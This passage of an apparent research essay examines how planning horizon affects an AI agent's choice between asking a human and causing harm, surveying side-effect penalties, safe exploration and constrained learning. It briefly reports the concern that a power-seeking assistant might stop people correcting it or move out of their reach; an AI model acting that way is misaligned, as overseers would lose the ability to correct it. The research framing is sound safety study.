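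A patient assistant may therefore cause interim harm to keep its options open. Suppose it knows that the clinic needs its phone line, but it can make a full backup of the old system only in the daytime with the line down. Without the backup, the clinic could never restore certain old features, and the assistant estimates that the ability to restore them is worth 1 a day on average. At γ = 0.999, the backup is worth 990 and the outage does about 600 more harm than night work, so the assistant takes the line down. At γ = 0.99, the backup is worth only 90, so it works at night.

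A wrong booking rule matters much less in this model than in the earlier calculations, because the manager will eventually correct it. It loses about 1 a day for perhaps ten days, compared with knowing the right rule. A patient assistant protects the ability to make later changes to either the interim phase or the steady state.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The assistant can't affect when the correction comes, and the human reveals the whole reward function at once. Before that, the assistant learns nothing about it. Turner and colleagues warn that in the real world, an assistant that seeks POWER might stop people from correcting it, or go where they can't easily reach it. The model assumes this can't happen. It also assumes that an agent can't get an early answer about the phone line by asking.

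Equivalently, the assistant maximises R̄ minus a penalty, which is p/(1 − p) times the value it has lost compared with doing nothing. The factor p/(1 − p) is one ninth at p = 0.1 and goes to zero as a correction becomes unlikely. An assistant that hardly expects to hear from the human has little reason to prepare for a change of goal. The paper mistakenly describes the factor as growing without limit in this case.

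Turner and colleagues tested whether attainable utility preservation, an existing method for avoiding side effects, does well by this standard. The method penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of randomly chosen goals. They compared it with an agent that only maximised its reward for reaching a goal square, using two small grid worlds. In one, the direct route pushes a crate permanently into a corner. In the other, the agent may bump into a person pacing back and forth. The correction came at step 10, and the score combined the reward up to then with the best return available afterwards.

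With 1,000 random reward functions, the cautious agent scored higher 78 percent of the time in the crate world but only 49 percent of the time in the world with the person. Avoiding the crate preserved options that were useful for many goals, while avoiding the person made little difference to a typical goal.

The cautious agent scored 472 higher in the world with the crate and 495 higher in the world with the person when the true reward function gave 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect. A single penalty of 2 can't produce differences that large. With the discount factor of 0.996, a penalty of 2 at every step adds up to 500, so the scoring evidently penalized even the collision at every step afterward, and neither world tested a one-time harm.

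## Damage that heals, damage that lasts and damage that recurs

The clinic's phone outage ends with the move, but the clinic may permanently lose a patient who couldn't get through. A longer planning horizon greatly increases the weight an agent gives to losing the patient, while the weight it gives to the outage barely changes.

Suppose an action does harm of size 1 on the day it happens, and a fraction δ of the harm remains after each further day. Its total weight is

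1 + γδ + (γδ)² + … = 1/(1 − γδ)

| Fraction left after each day (δ) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (over within the day) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 (lasts about 10 days) | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 (lasts about 100 days) | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 1 (permanent) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

A harm's weight depends mostly on whichever is shorter, how long the harm lasts or the agent's effective horizon. A harm that lasts about 1,000 days looks nearly permanent to an agent with a 100-day horizon, with a weight of 91 out of a possible 100. The same harm looks temporary to an agent with a 10,000-day horizon, with a weight of 909 out of a possible 10,000.

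A harm's duration is a poor guide to its severity. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, list reversibility and severity as separate properties of a side effect, so a side effect can be both severe and reversible. Pain, fright, an outage, or an afternoon in which strangers could have read the patients' records can all be both. At a daily discount factor of γ = 0.999, a single day of pain of size 500 weighs half as much as a permanent nuisance of size 1 a day.

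### Asking about permanent harm, or just avoiding it

A long horizon can make a question about permanent damage as valuable as a question about goals. Suppose the agent could delete the clinic's old archive. Deletion gains 1 a day in storage if nobody needs the archive and loses 3 a day if somebody does. Both cases are equally likely. Without an answer, the agent keeps the archive. With an answer, it has a 50% chance of gaining 1 a day forever, so the answer is worth 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999.

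The value grows like this because keeping the archive also means giving something up forever. Night work burdens the clinic for only ten days. In the version where night work carries a loss of 50 a day, an agent that doesn't ask takes the phone line down in working hours. Suppose that, if the clinic needs the line, some patients also never come back, which adds a loss every day after the move. At γ = 0.999, the agent switches to night work without asking once that lasting loss exceeds 0.2 a day. The threshold is 2.1 a day at γ = 0.99 and 37 a day at γ = 0.9.

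The risk of a small permanent loss thus leads an agent that is far-sighted enough to protect all the other patients from the outage too. It gives the agent much less reason to ask. The value of the answer rises from 149 to 249 and can't go higher, because the answer can only save the agent a 50% chance of ten unnecessary nights. A far-sighted agent may therefore respond to a permanent risk with caution and still not ask. If every patient comes back, a longer horizon gives the agent no extra reason to be cautious or to ask.

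### Harm that leaves no trace in the agent's model

This protection depends on the agent knowing that the harm lasts. Suppose its description of the world includes whether the phone line works and which appointments it has transferred, but not which patients have stopped calling. The day after the line comes back, that description is the same as if the line had never gone down. Every candidate reward function over those states then gives the same future reward with or without the outage, so the agent treats the permanent harm as if it had healed.

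The agent counts the lost patient for one day, but the true weight is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, so the error is largest for the agent with the longest planning horizon. It also can't ask whether losing a patient matters, because its model contains nothing that corresponds to the question. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) has agents learn about side effects from human feedback, and lists a rich enough state description as a requirement. A designer could instead assign the full weight of 1,000 to the action that caused the harm, but only if somebody realises that patients may leave for good.

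### Disruptions that come round again

Suppose the clinic replaces its software every two years and the same agent handles each move. Before discounting, the phone-line answer is worth 100 for each remaining move. Krueger and colleagues' count of remaining episodes works the same way. The answer gains 100 every 730 days, or about 0.14 a day, for as long as the clinic keeps replacing its software. Its discounted value no longer levels off as the planning horizon grows. It is 192 at γ = 0.999 and about 1,420 at γ = 0.9999.

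The booking answer gains 1 a day on the other 720 days of each cycle. However patient the agent is, this answer is worth at most 7.2 times as much as the phone-line answer, whereas with a single move the ratio grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. Even an agent that maximises its average reward has a reason to ask about the phone line when the outages recur, because they lower the average.

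If the agent works for a different clinic each time, an answer's value depends on whether it carries over to later clinics. Suppose the agent starts a new move every 100 days, and all the clinics depend equally on their phones but each wants its own booking rule. One answer about phones then applies to every later move and is worth about 1,046 at γ = 0.999, slightly more than the 990 for one clinic's booking rule. If the clinics also agree about booking rules, the values of both answers increase by the same factor, and the booking answer is still worth about ten times as much as the phone answer.

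None of this helps if the designer scores each move separately, or if the agent forgets the answer between moves. The agent then counts only one move, and the phone-line question is again worth at most 100.

### Asking for help when a mistake can't be undone

The strongest theoretical results about asking for help concern permanent damage. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a new situation in each of many rounds and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, and the paper's examples include serious medical errors.

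The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe in each of 1,000 rounds has payoffs that sum to 999 out of a possible 1,000, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is only 37 percent. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

In general, the agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and picks the safe action in each one independently, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. The number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds.

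For example, if a million rounds are divided into 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections. It guesses wrong half the time. With the steepest payoffs that the proof allows, a wrong guess causes a catastrophe about once in 40,000 times. Over 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

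The outlook is much better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the rate of asking go to zero as the number of rounds grows, under two conditions:

- **Local generalisation:** what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation. (The impossibility result holds even with this condition.)
- **A learnable mentor:** the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. In technical terms, the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the situations don't concentrate too heavily on a few points.

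The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method that weighs candidate policies. It occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks when it is about to take an action and the current situation is too far from every earlier situation in which the mentor took that action.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to an agent that must also earn reward, in a world where it can't get back from some states. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" example, one action permanently leads to high reward and another to low reward, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one or asking. Under much the same conditions, and if the agent observes the whole state, its average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking goes to zero.

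The rate falls slowly. If each situation has ten numerical features, the formula allows about 530,000 questions in a million steps, leaving out constants.

These agents ask because a situation is unfamiliar and don't estimate what the answer is worth, so a valuable question about the booking rule can't stop them from asking about the phone line. They ask in more situations when the run is longer. In the 2025 algorithm, with one feature, a situation counts as unfamiliar if its distance from the relevant earlier ones is more than 0.1 in a run of 100 steps, or more than 0.01 in a run of 10,000.

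The main guarantees still leave out harm that heals. The product of payoffs counts only irreparable harm, and the 2025 guarantee counts ordinary reward only on average. With one feature, and again leaving out constants, the 2025 guarantee allows a total shortfall of 1,000 over 10,000 steps and about 31,600 over a million, so the average shortfall drops from 0.1 to 0.03 per step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a ten-day outage can reduce total reward by at most 10, which doesn't affect whether the average shortfall goes to zero.

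This is a gap in the guarantee, and the agent may behave better than the guarantee requires. The 2024 paper also proves that the total shortfall goes to zero when payoffs are added instead of multiplied. That theorem would also cover recoverable harm if the harm in each round satisfied local generalisation, although it compares the agent with the mentor only in the situations the agent encounters.

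Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe the usual approach, in which a mentor can prevent irreparable errors while ordinary ones still happen. Their own agent has no mentor, but it can abstain and receive a guaranteed reward of zero. The clinic's agent has no such option in the middle of the move, because if it stops work while the phone line is down, the line stays down.

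### What side-effect measures count

Another way to limit harm is to penalise the agent for changes that its task doesn't require. Nobody then has to list everything that matters or answer questions about it. Most of these penalties depend on what remains afterwards or on what the agent could still do, so they give little or no weight to damage that heals.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose, compares the agent's present state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

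penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(present, s), 0)

The reachability R(x, s) is the expected value of γᵣᴺ, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to s and γᵣ is a separate discount factor. At γᵣ = 1, the measure penalises only changes that the agent can't reverse. At γᵣ = 0.99, it also penalises delay. If the agent can restore the phone line in one step, the outage lowers the reachability of any state with a working line by at most 0.01. Deleting the archive can lower the reachability of a state that includes the archive by up to 1. At γᵣ = 0.999, the limit for the outage falls to 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues note that the measure accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for any negative reward on the way.

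The version with γᵣ = 1 was among the best in the tests that compared the agent's state with the state that would have resulted if it had never acted. The scores depended on outcomes such as whether a box ended up in a corner and whether a vase was still intact, so ignoring reversible changes did not lower this version's score.

*Attainable utility preservation*, the method tested earlier with the crate and the pacing person, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) use a discount factor of 0.996, so the return from one of these goals can reach 250, and a delay of one step lowers it by at most 1. When they tried low discount factors, the agent was penalised substantially just for moving, because the returns then depended on its immediate surroundings. In their grid world, contact with the person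 removes the person, so the test could not show how the method treats an injury that heals.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. They reward the agent for being able to complete possible future tasks, with a weight of 1 in the final state and 1 − γ at each earlier step. Ten interim days therefore have a combined weight of at most 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999. Even this small weight applies to the agent's ability to complete future tasks, not to what the patients go through.

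The same paper identifies a problem with comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment. For example, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door again. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gets no penalty for leaving the door open. Similarly, once the clinic's phone line is down, leaving it down is the default, and the agent has no reason to restore it early.

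*SafeLife* is a set of test levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. To score side effects, *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) runs the world for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished and compares the average pattern with that of a world in which the agent never acted. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that the averaging gives the world time to settle.

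In some levels, the agent can walk through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that soon grow back and "erase any signs of the agent's intrusion". Wainwright and Eckersley want a safe agent to choose the yellow ones. This is the right choice for cells, which feel nothing, but under the same score, ten days of pain would count as harmless if the patient had recovered by the time of measurement.

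Later work still uses these ideas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises drops in expected return compared with doing nothing for one step, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites reachability and reversibility as the forms of side-effect avoidance in reinforcement learning. An agent that consulted the manager only when such a penalty was high would ask before deleting the archive, but probably not before taking down the phone line.

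Two methods score harm when it happens, so either could count an outage that causes no lasting damage. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein's agent learns a penalty for side effects that people notice immediately after an action, such as dirt on a rug after the agent pushes a box across it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a harm term at each time step, based on a comparison with a reference action.

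| Measure | What it compares | Does a healed outage count? |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability (Krakovna and colleagues) | States the agent can still reach | Not at γᵣ = 1; otherwise only as a delay |
| Attainable utility preservation (Turner and colleagues) | Ability to pursue other goals | Only through its effect on those goals |
| Future tasks (Krakovna and colleagues) | Ability to do later tasks | Barely; each interim step has a weight of 1 − γ |
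| SafeLife (Wainwright and Eckersley) | The world after the agent has finished | No |
| Learned penalty (Saisubramanian and colleagues) | Side effects noticed right after an action | Yes |
| *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Harm at each step against a reference action | Yes |

The agent puts its task ahead of the learned penalty, and may give up task reward to avoid a side effect only up to a set limit, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call the slack. If a designer sets the slack as a percentage of the total reward, a longer horizon helps the patients. With the original figures, the new system is worth 181 at γ = 0.99 and 1,980 at γ = 0.999, so a slack of 15 percent is 27 at the shorter horizon and 297 at the longer one. Working at night to keep the phone line up reduces the reward by 191 and 199 respectively, so only the agent with the longer horizon can do it within the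 slack.

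## Harm during learning: evidence from safe exploration

The clinic's agent could learn whether the phone line can go down in working hours without asking anyone, by taking it down for a day and counting the complaints. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this exploration. Exploring takes none of the manager's time, but any harm falls on the patients.

### When an experiment looks worthwhile

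The simplest model of exploration is a two-option bandit, a repeated choice between two options with uncertain rewards. Suppose the clinic's new system is running, and its booking rule is worth 1 a day. Another rule has a 20 percent chance of being worth 2 a day. Otherwise it shuts some patients out and loses 50 a day. A one-day trial shows which. On that day, the expected reward is 40.6 lower than under the present rule. In return, the agent has a 20 percent chance of gaining an extra 1 on every later day, so the trial is worth

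0.2γ/(1 − γ) − 40.6.

The agent could also pay a fee of 5 to ask the manager, who knows her patients well enough to answer.

| γ | Value of a one-day trial | Value of asking, after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −38.8 | −3 |
| 0.99 | −20.8 | 15 |
| 0.999 | 159.2 | 195 |

The harm is limited to one day while the gain continues afterward, so the agent runs the trial once its effective horizon exceeds 204 days. If the bad rule lost 500 a day, the threshold would be about 2,000 days. A patient enough agent will accept almost any one-day harm for information it can use forever.

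However, asking is better than the trial by 35.8 at every horizon. A longer horizon gives the agent a stronger reason to learn, but it doesn't favour experiments over questions. The patients are at risk when the agent can't ask, for example because it has used up its questions, or when the designer has set the fee badly. With rescaled returns and a fee of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the agent never asks, because the answer is worth only 0.2 at any horizon. At γ = 0.999 the expected loss from the trial is 0.04 in the same units, so the agent experiments on the patients instead.

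The horizon matters less if the experiment is about the interim phase. Suppose the agent takes the phone line down on the first day of the move and can see by evening whether the clinic needs it. Compared with working at night throughout, this is worth 35 at γ = 0.9, 66 at γ = 0.99 and 70 at γ = 0.999. Like the value of any interim answer, it levels off. (All this assumes that the agent can see the harm. Patients who can't get through may not complain, and then the outage looks harmless.)

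A longer horizon can also make an agent keep experimenting after earlier attempts have failed. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it gives 0 forever. With γ = 0.9, the agent should try the second action at the start. If it tries again at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that the action will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103, and no later try is worth the lost reward. With γ = 0.999, by the same calculation, another try is worthwhile from step 112.

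### Why a long-run guarantee requires dangerous experiments

Cohen and colleagues' main result concerns *asymptotically optimal* agents. In any environment that a computer program could describe, such an agent's expected return eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best return available from its current position. This standard excludes past losses, so an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as any agent could from inside the trap.

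According to the theorem, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated. The theorem applies equally to the deletion of every patient record in the clinic.

The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven": no course of action leads to nearly the highest possible reward forever. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent has deleted records a few times and never does so again, although it keeps having the chance. A second environment could be identical up to that point, except that the next deletion brings the highest possible reward forever. The agent's experience fits both environments equally well. In the second, it falls short of the best return forever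 because it never makes that deletion. An asymptotically optimal agent can't do that, so it must keep trying everything. If each attempt has at least a 1 percent chance of causing the event, the chance of avoiding it through 500 attempts is below 1 percent, and it keeps falling with further attempts.

The theorem holds whatever the agent's planning horizon, provided that its discounting gives the future a finite total weight. It applies to an agent with γ = 0.9 as much as to one with γ = 0.999. The danger comes from requiring the agent to do well eventually in every possible environment. An agent that simply maximises expected discounted reward doesn't meet that requirement and may stop exploring when the risk looks too great, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

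Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. As with Plaut and colleagues' agent, the rate at which it defers falls to zero, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. How much harm it does while learning depends on how careful the mentor is.

Mentee has one advantage over an agent that asks questions. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never carry out a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, even though she wouldn't recognise the danger. For example, the clinic's manager might approve a plan that she would never have followed herself.

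### Counting harm throughout training

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer defines a cost for unsafe events, separate from the reward, and limits the total cost of each attempt at the task. None of the experiments described here lets the agent ask a human questions or varies the discount factor to measure its effect on harm. They can show whether a method of training or scoring agents counts interim harm, but not which questions a patient agent would leave out.

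Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) for counting harm during training as well as afterwards. They built Safety Gym, in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons and push boxes while avoiding hazards. They measured the final policy's reward and cost, as well as the average cost per step over all of training. With a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step attempt, a robot that stays within the limit on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025 per step.

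Ray and colleagues warn that a much longer run could "average away" harm done early on. Suppose a robot has a cost of 0.1 per step for its first million steps and 0.01 per step afterwards. Over two million steps, the average is 0.055, more than twice the permitted limit. Over ten million steps, it is 0.019, which is within the limit, although the early harm is the same.

In Ray and colleagues' tests on 18 environments, the two most reliable constrained algorithms finished only slightly over the limit, by about 2 to 3 percent of the excess of a standard algorithm that ignored safety. Their cost rate over training was about a quarter of the standard algorithm's. The cost rate includes costs within the limit, so the gap between these two figures doesn't show that training was especially harmful. Ray and colleagues do give a reason to expect harm during training. Algorithms that keep no record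 of past experience must "continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

Many safety benchmarks still compare only the reward and cost of the final policy, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024). *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) also measures how far four training methods exceeded the cost limit over 500 million steps of training. In one task, a simulated humanoid must move forward without breaking a speed limit. All four methods finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. The fourth, FOCOPS, never exceeded it but barely learned the task.

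P3O did the most harm during training. On the humanoid task, the amount by which it exceeded the safety limit, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself. Yet it had the highest reward of the safe methods in eight of 24 final comparisons, more than any other method. It also learned faster than two of the other methods on five of the eight tasks where Tomilin and colleagues measured training. Someone choosing a method from the final scores alone would therefore tend to pick the one that did the most harm during training.

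Some of this harm is hard to avoid when the agent has nobody to consult. In two of the navigation tasks, every method noticeably exceeded the limit, because the agent had to discover which behaviour was unsafe before it could avoid it. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports far fewer violations late in training than early on.

A method can sometimes avoid harm during learning without giving up performance. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a method on a map of Martian terrain. The method explored without violating the safety limit and then earned an average reward of 0.98. An earlier method violated the limit once and earned 0.57. The safer method also identified almost three times as many safe places to go.

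### When later caution cancels earlier harm

Suppose the agent handles a hundred clinic moves, one after another, and the limit is ten patients per move who can't get through. There are two ways to add up the violations:

weak total = sum over all moves of (patients − 10)

strong total = sum over all moves of max(patients − 10, 0)

The weak total lets a safe move cancel a harmful one, whereas the strong total counts only the excess.

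| Patients who can't get through | Weak total | Strong total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in every move | 0 | 0 |
| 18 and 2 in alternate moves | 0 | 400 |
| 46 in each of the first 10 moves, then 6 in each of the other 90 | 0 | 360 |

We would expect the last pattern from an agent that learns by trial and error. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) explains that later safe episodes can't make up for large early violations under the strong total. The weak total allows this, and a longer run makes it easier. Over a thousand moves, the agent could cancel the same early harm by staying less than half a patient below the limit from then on.

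Cancelling also happens in practice. Many constrained algorithms use an adjustable penalty for unsafe behaviour. The penalty rises when the agent exceeds the safety limit and falls when the agent stays below it, which makes unsafe behaviour worthwhile again. The agent can therefore swing between being too cautious and causing too much harm. Until recently, the guarantees for these algorithms covered only the weak total.

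In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) ran a standard algorithm of this kind on a small random problem in which reward and safety conflicted. It kept breaking the safety limit throughout the run, although safer episodes offset the violations on average. Their own algorithm, which adds terms to damp these swings, settled on a safe policy. The standard algorithm looked safer than theirs by the weak total but less safe by the strong one.

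Müller and colleagues guarantee that the strong total grows no faster than about K^0.93, where K is the number of episodes. Leaving out constants, that allows 380,000 over a million episodes. The standard algorithm's guarantee for the weak total is about K^0.5, or 1,000 over the same number of episodes. Müller and colleagues think their bound is too pessimistic, and their simulations did better. They also note that without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid all violations in an unknown environment, because the agent can't know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. An agent that can ask a person can find out without trying the action.

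Other algorithms do better on the strong total but need more information at the start, or learn more slowly. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm whose strong total grows as about K^0.5, but someone must supply a policy that is already safe. The agent repeats that policy for a while before trying anything else. For a racing car, the safe policy could be to drive very slowly in the middle of the track.

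*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) is motivated by harms that can't be averaged out, such as the irreversible damage a few severe errors may do in automated anaesthesia. Its algorithm aims well below the limit at first, when it has the least data, and moves closer as it learns. Total strong violation then stays almost constant however long the run. In exchange, the guaranteed bound on lost reward grows as T^(5/6), where T is the number of episodes. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 100,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for the algorithms that learn fastest but let violations keep growing.

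Reward can also cancel out, because an agent that breaks the safety limit can earn more than the best safe policy, and this surplus can hide poor results elsewhere. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that the amount hidden is at most a fixed multiple of the total violation.

Even the strong total usually allows cancelling within an episode, because it applies the limit to the episode's total. An agent that cuts off ten patients on one day of the move and none on the other nine stays within the limit. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) instead applies the limit to every step.

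### Keeping up with a baseline

*Conservative exploration* compares the agent with something already known to work. The agent may experiment, but at every moment its total reward so far has to be at least a set share of what an existing policy, the baseline, would have earned. An early version, *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), has a company try out new strategies against its current one. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to tasks where actions change what the agent can do next. In simplified form, their condition is that for every time t,

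expected reward up to t ≥ (1 − α) × the baseline's expected reward up to t,

where α is the share of reward that the agent may lose.

Garcelon and colleagues first considered comparing the policies' average long-run rewards instead, but rejected this because an agent could meet the condition and "still perform quite poorly in practice". Like any average-reward objective, this condition would not count the clinic's phone outage. They also rejected a condition based on the rewards the agent actually received, because even the best policy could fail to meet it through bad luck.

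The condition requires the agent to build up a surplus before it experiments. Suppose the agent wants to try the new booking rule, with the present rule as the baseline and α = 0.1. Each ordinary day earns 1 and the agent needs only 0.9, so it saves 0.1. The new rule might lose 50 on the day of the trial, and the condition must hold even then, so the agent has to wait 509 days before running the trial. At γ = 0.999, this delay reduces the trial's value from 159 to about 96.

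This is a lot for one experiment, but it doesn't grow with the length of the run. Garcelon and colleagues prove that their algorithm still learns well over time. Their proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other whatever policy it follows, which rules out permanent damage. They also warn that returning to the baseline may not rebuild the savings immediately, because an experiment can leave the agent in a worse state than the baseline would ever reach.

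In the clinic, the condition delays the harm but doesn't prevent it. If the new rule is bad, patients still lose a day's access to appointments, about 17 months later. The condition allows this because the agent's months of good service cancel out the loss in advance. A looser variant in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) checks the condition only at set times, as a manager might every few days. The agent can then do harm between checks if it makes up the loss before the next one.

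*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) notes that most of these methods build up savings early and use them later. The paper instead requires the agent to stay close to the baseline in every episode. If each day at the clinic counted as an episode, the agent could never run the trial, because savings from earlier days could not offset a possible loss of 50. It would have to ask the manager about the new rule or do without it.

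## What language-model agents ask about and what they leave out

When a language-model agent decides whether to ask something, any weight it gives the future comes from its training. It doesn't add up discounted rewards before it writes a message or calls a tool. Its "horizon" can mean how far into the future outcomes counted toward its training reward, or how long its present task runs. These can differ, since developers may have rated a model one reply at a time and then given it a ten-day job.

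The theory also assumes a reward at every step, whereas developers often score an agent only on the finished job. If developers had rewarded the clinic's agent in training only for a working appointment system, the phone outage would not have affected that reward, however long the move took. The agent might then skip the same questions as one with a very long horizon, although no discount factor was involved.

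### Training on one reply or on what follows

Developers usually train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies, which discourages clarifying questions, as Laidlaw and colleagues observed. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters see the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next reply only. In the flight example, a rater would have to compare a finished booking with a reply that only asks a question.

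Zhang and colleagues instead simulated the user's answer to each question, had the model reply again, and preferred whichever first message led to the answer the user expected. When there was a tie, they preferred answering directly. They tested three small models on 1,960 factual queries, 1,172 of them ambiguous, and scored the answers by their overlap with what each user expected (F1).

| Model | Queries met with a question, before | After | Answer score, before | After |
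|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12% | 56% | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 | 40% | 57% | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| Gemma | 43% | 61% | 20.3 | 24.6 |

The "before" models had learned from examples and had no preference training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of looking one turn further. A closer comparison is between two groups of models that always asked a question. One group learned from an existing reward model built on ratings of single replies, and the other learned from the outcome after the user had answered. Training on outcomes raised the score from 28.3 to 32.8 for Llama 2, from 30.9 to 36.5 for Llama 3 and from 29.5 to 33.9 for Gemma. Looking a turn ahead seems to improve the questions. It probably also makes models ask more often, but the evidence for that is weaker.

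This agrees with the formulas, in which a very short horizon suppresses any question whose benefit comes later. It is not evidence about interim questions, since looking up a fact has no interim phase. Two turns is also still a short horizon. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) notes that most reinforcement learning for language models covers a single turn, and *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) calls training for longer collaboration an "urgent yet open problem".

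What the reward measures matters as well as how far ahead it looks. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent that handles retail and airline requests. Each question earned

reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation),

averaged over the pieces of text in a written statement of the user's goal. A question scores well if the answer makes that statement easier to predict. Before training, the model asked 4.2 questions per task and the agent succeeded on 14.9 percent of tasks. Afterwards it asked 1.3 and the agent succeeded on 17.8 percent. When Deng and colleagues rewarded the model for questions that another language model judged to be good ones, it asked 2.9 and success fell to 13.2 percent.

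Suppose a designer trained the clinic's agent this way, with the written goal of moving the appointments and holding back urgent slots each morning. The agent would earn a reward for asking about the booking rule, but little or no reward for asking about the phone line unless someone had thought to include the phone line in the goal.

### Computing what a question is worth

An agent can also estimate the value of a question while it works, without special training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, from September 2026, presents a method called REVOIR that does this with a language model at every stage:

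1. The model writes several guesses at what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It proposes questions and simulates the user's answers under those guesses.
3. For each simulated answer it reweights the guesses, finds the best action it could then take, and estimates the reward.
4. It averages these rewards and subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer.
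5. It asks if the result is higher than the value of acting now, which includes the chance that the user will correct a mistake.

The method looks only one question ahead, so this is the greedy value of information.

In a simulated household, REVOIR carried out cooking tasks, such as making an omelette, for users with hidden preferences, such as one for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 58.8 percent of the preferences of users like those in its examples and 56.0 percent for new users. A model trained specifically in when to ask satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Without examples of other users, it satisfied about 50 percent, roughly the same as the agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

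These are good results for questions about the finished meal. The model behind them has no place for the clinic's phone line, however. It defines the reward as

reward = G(state, intent) − C(messages and actions).

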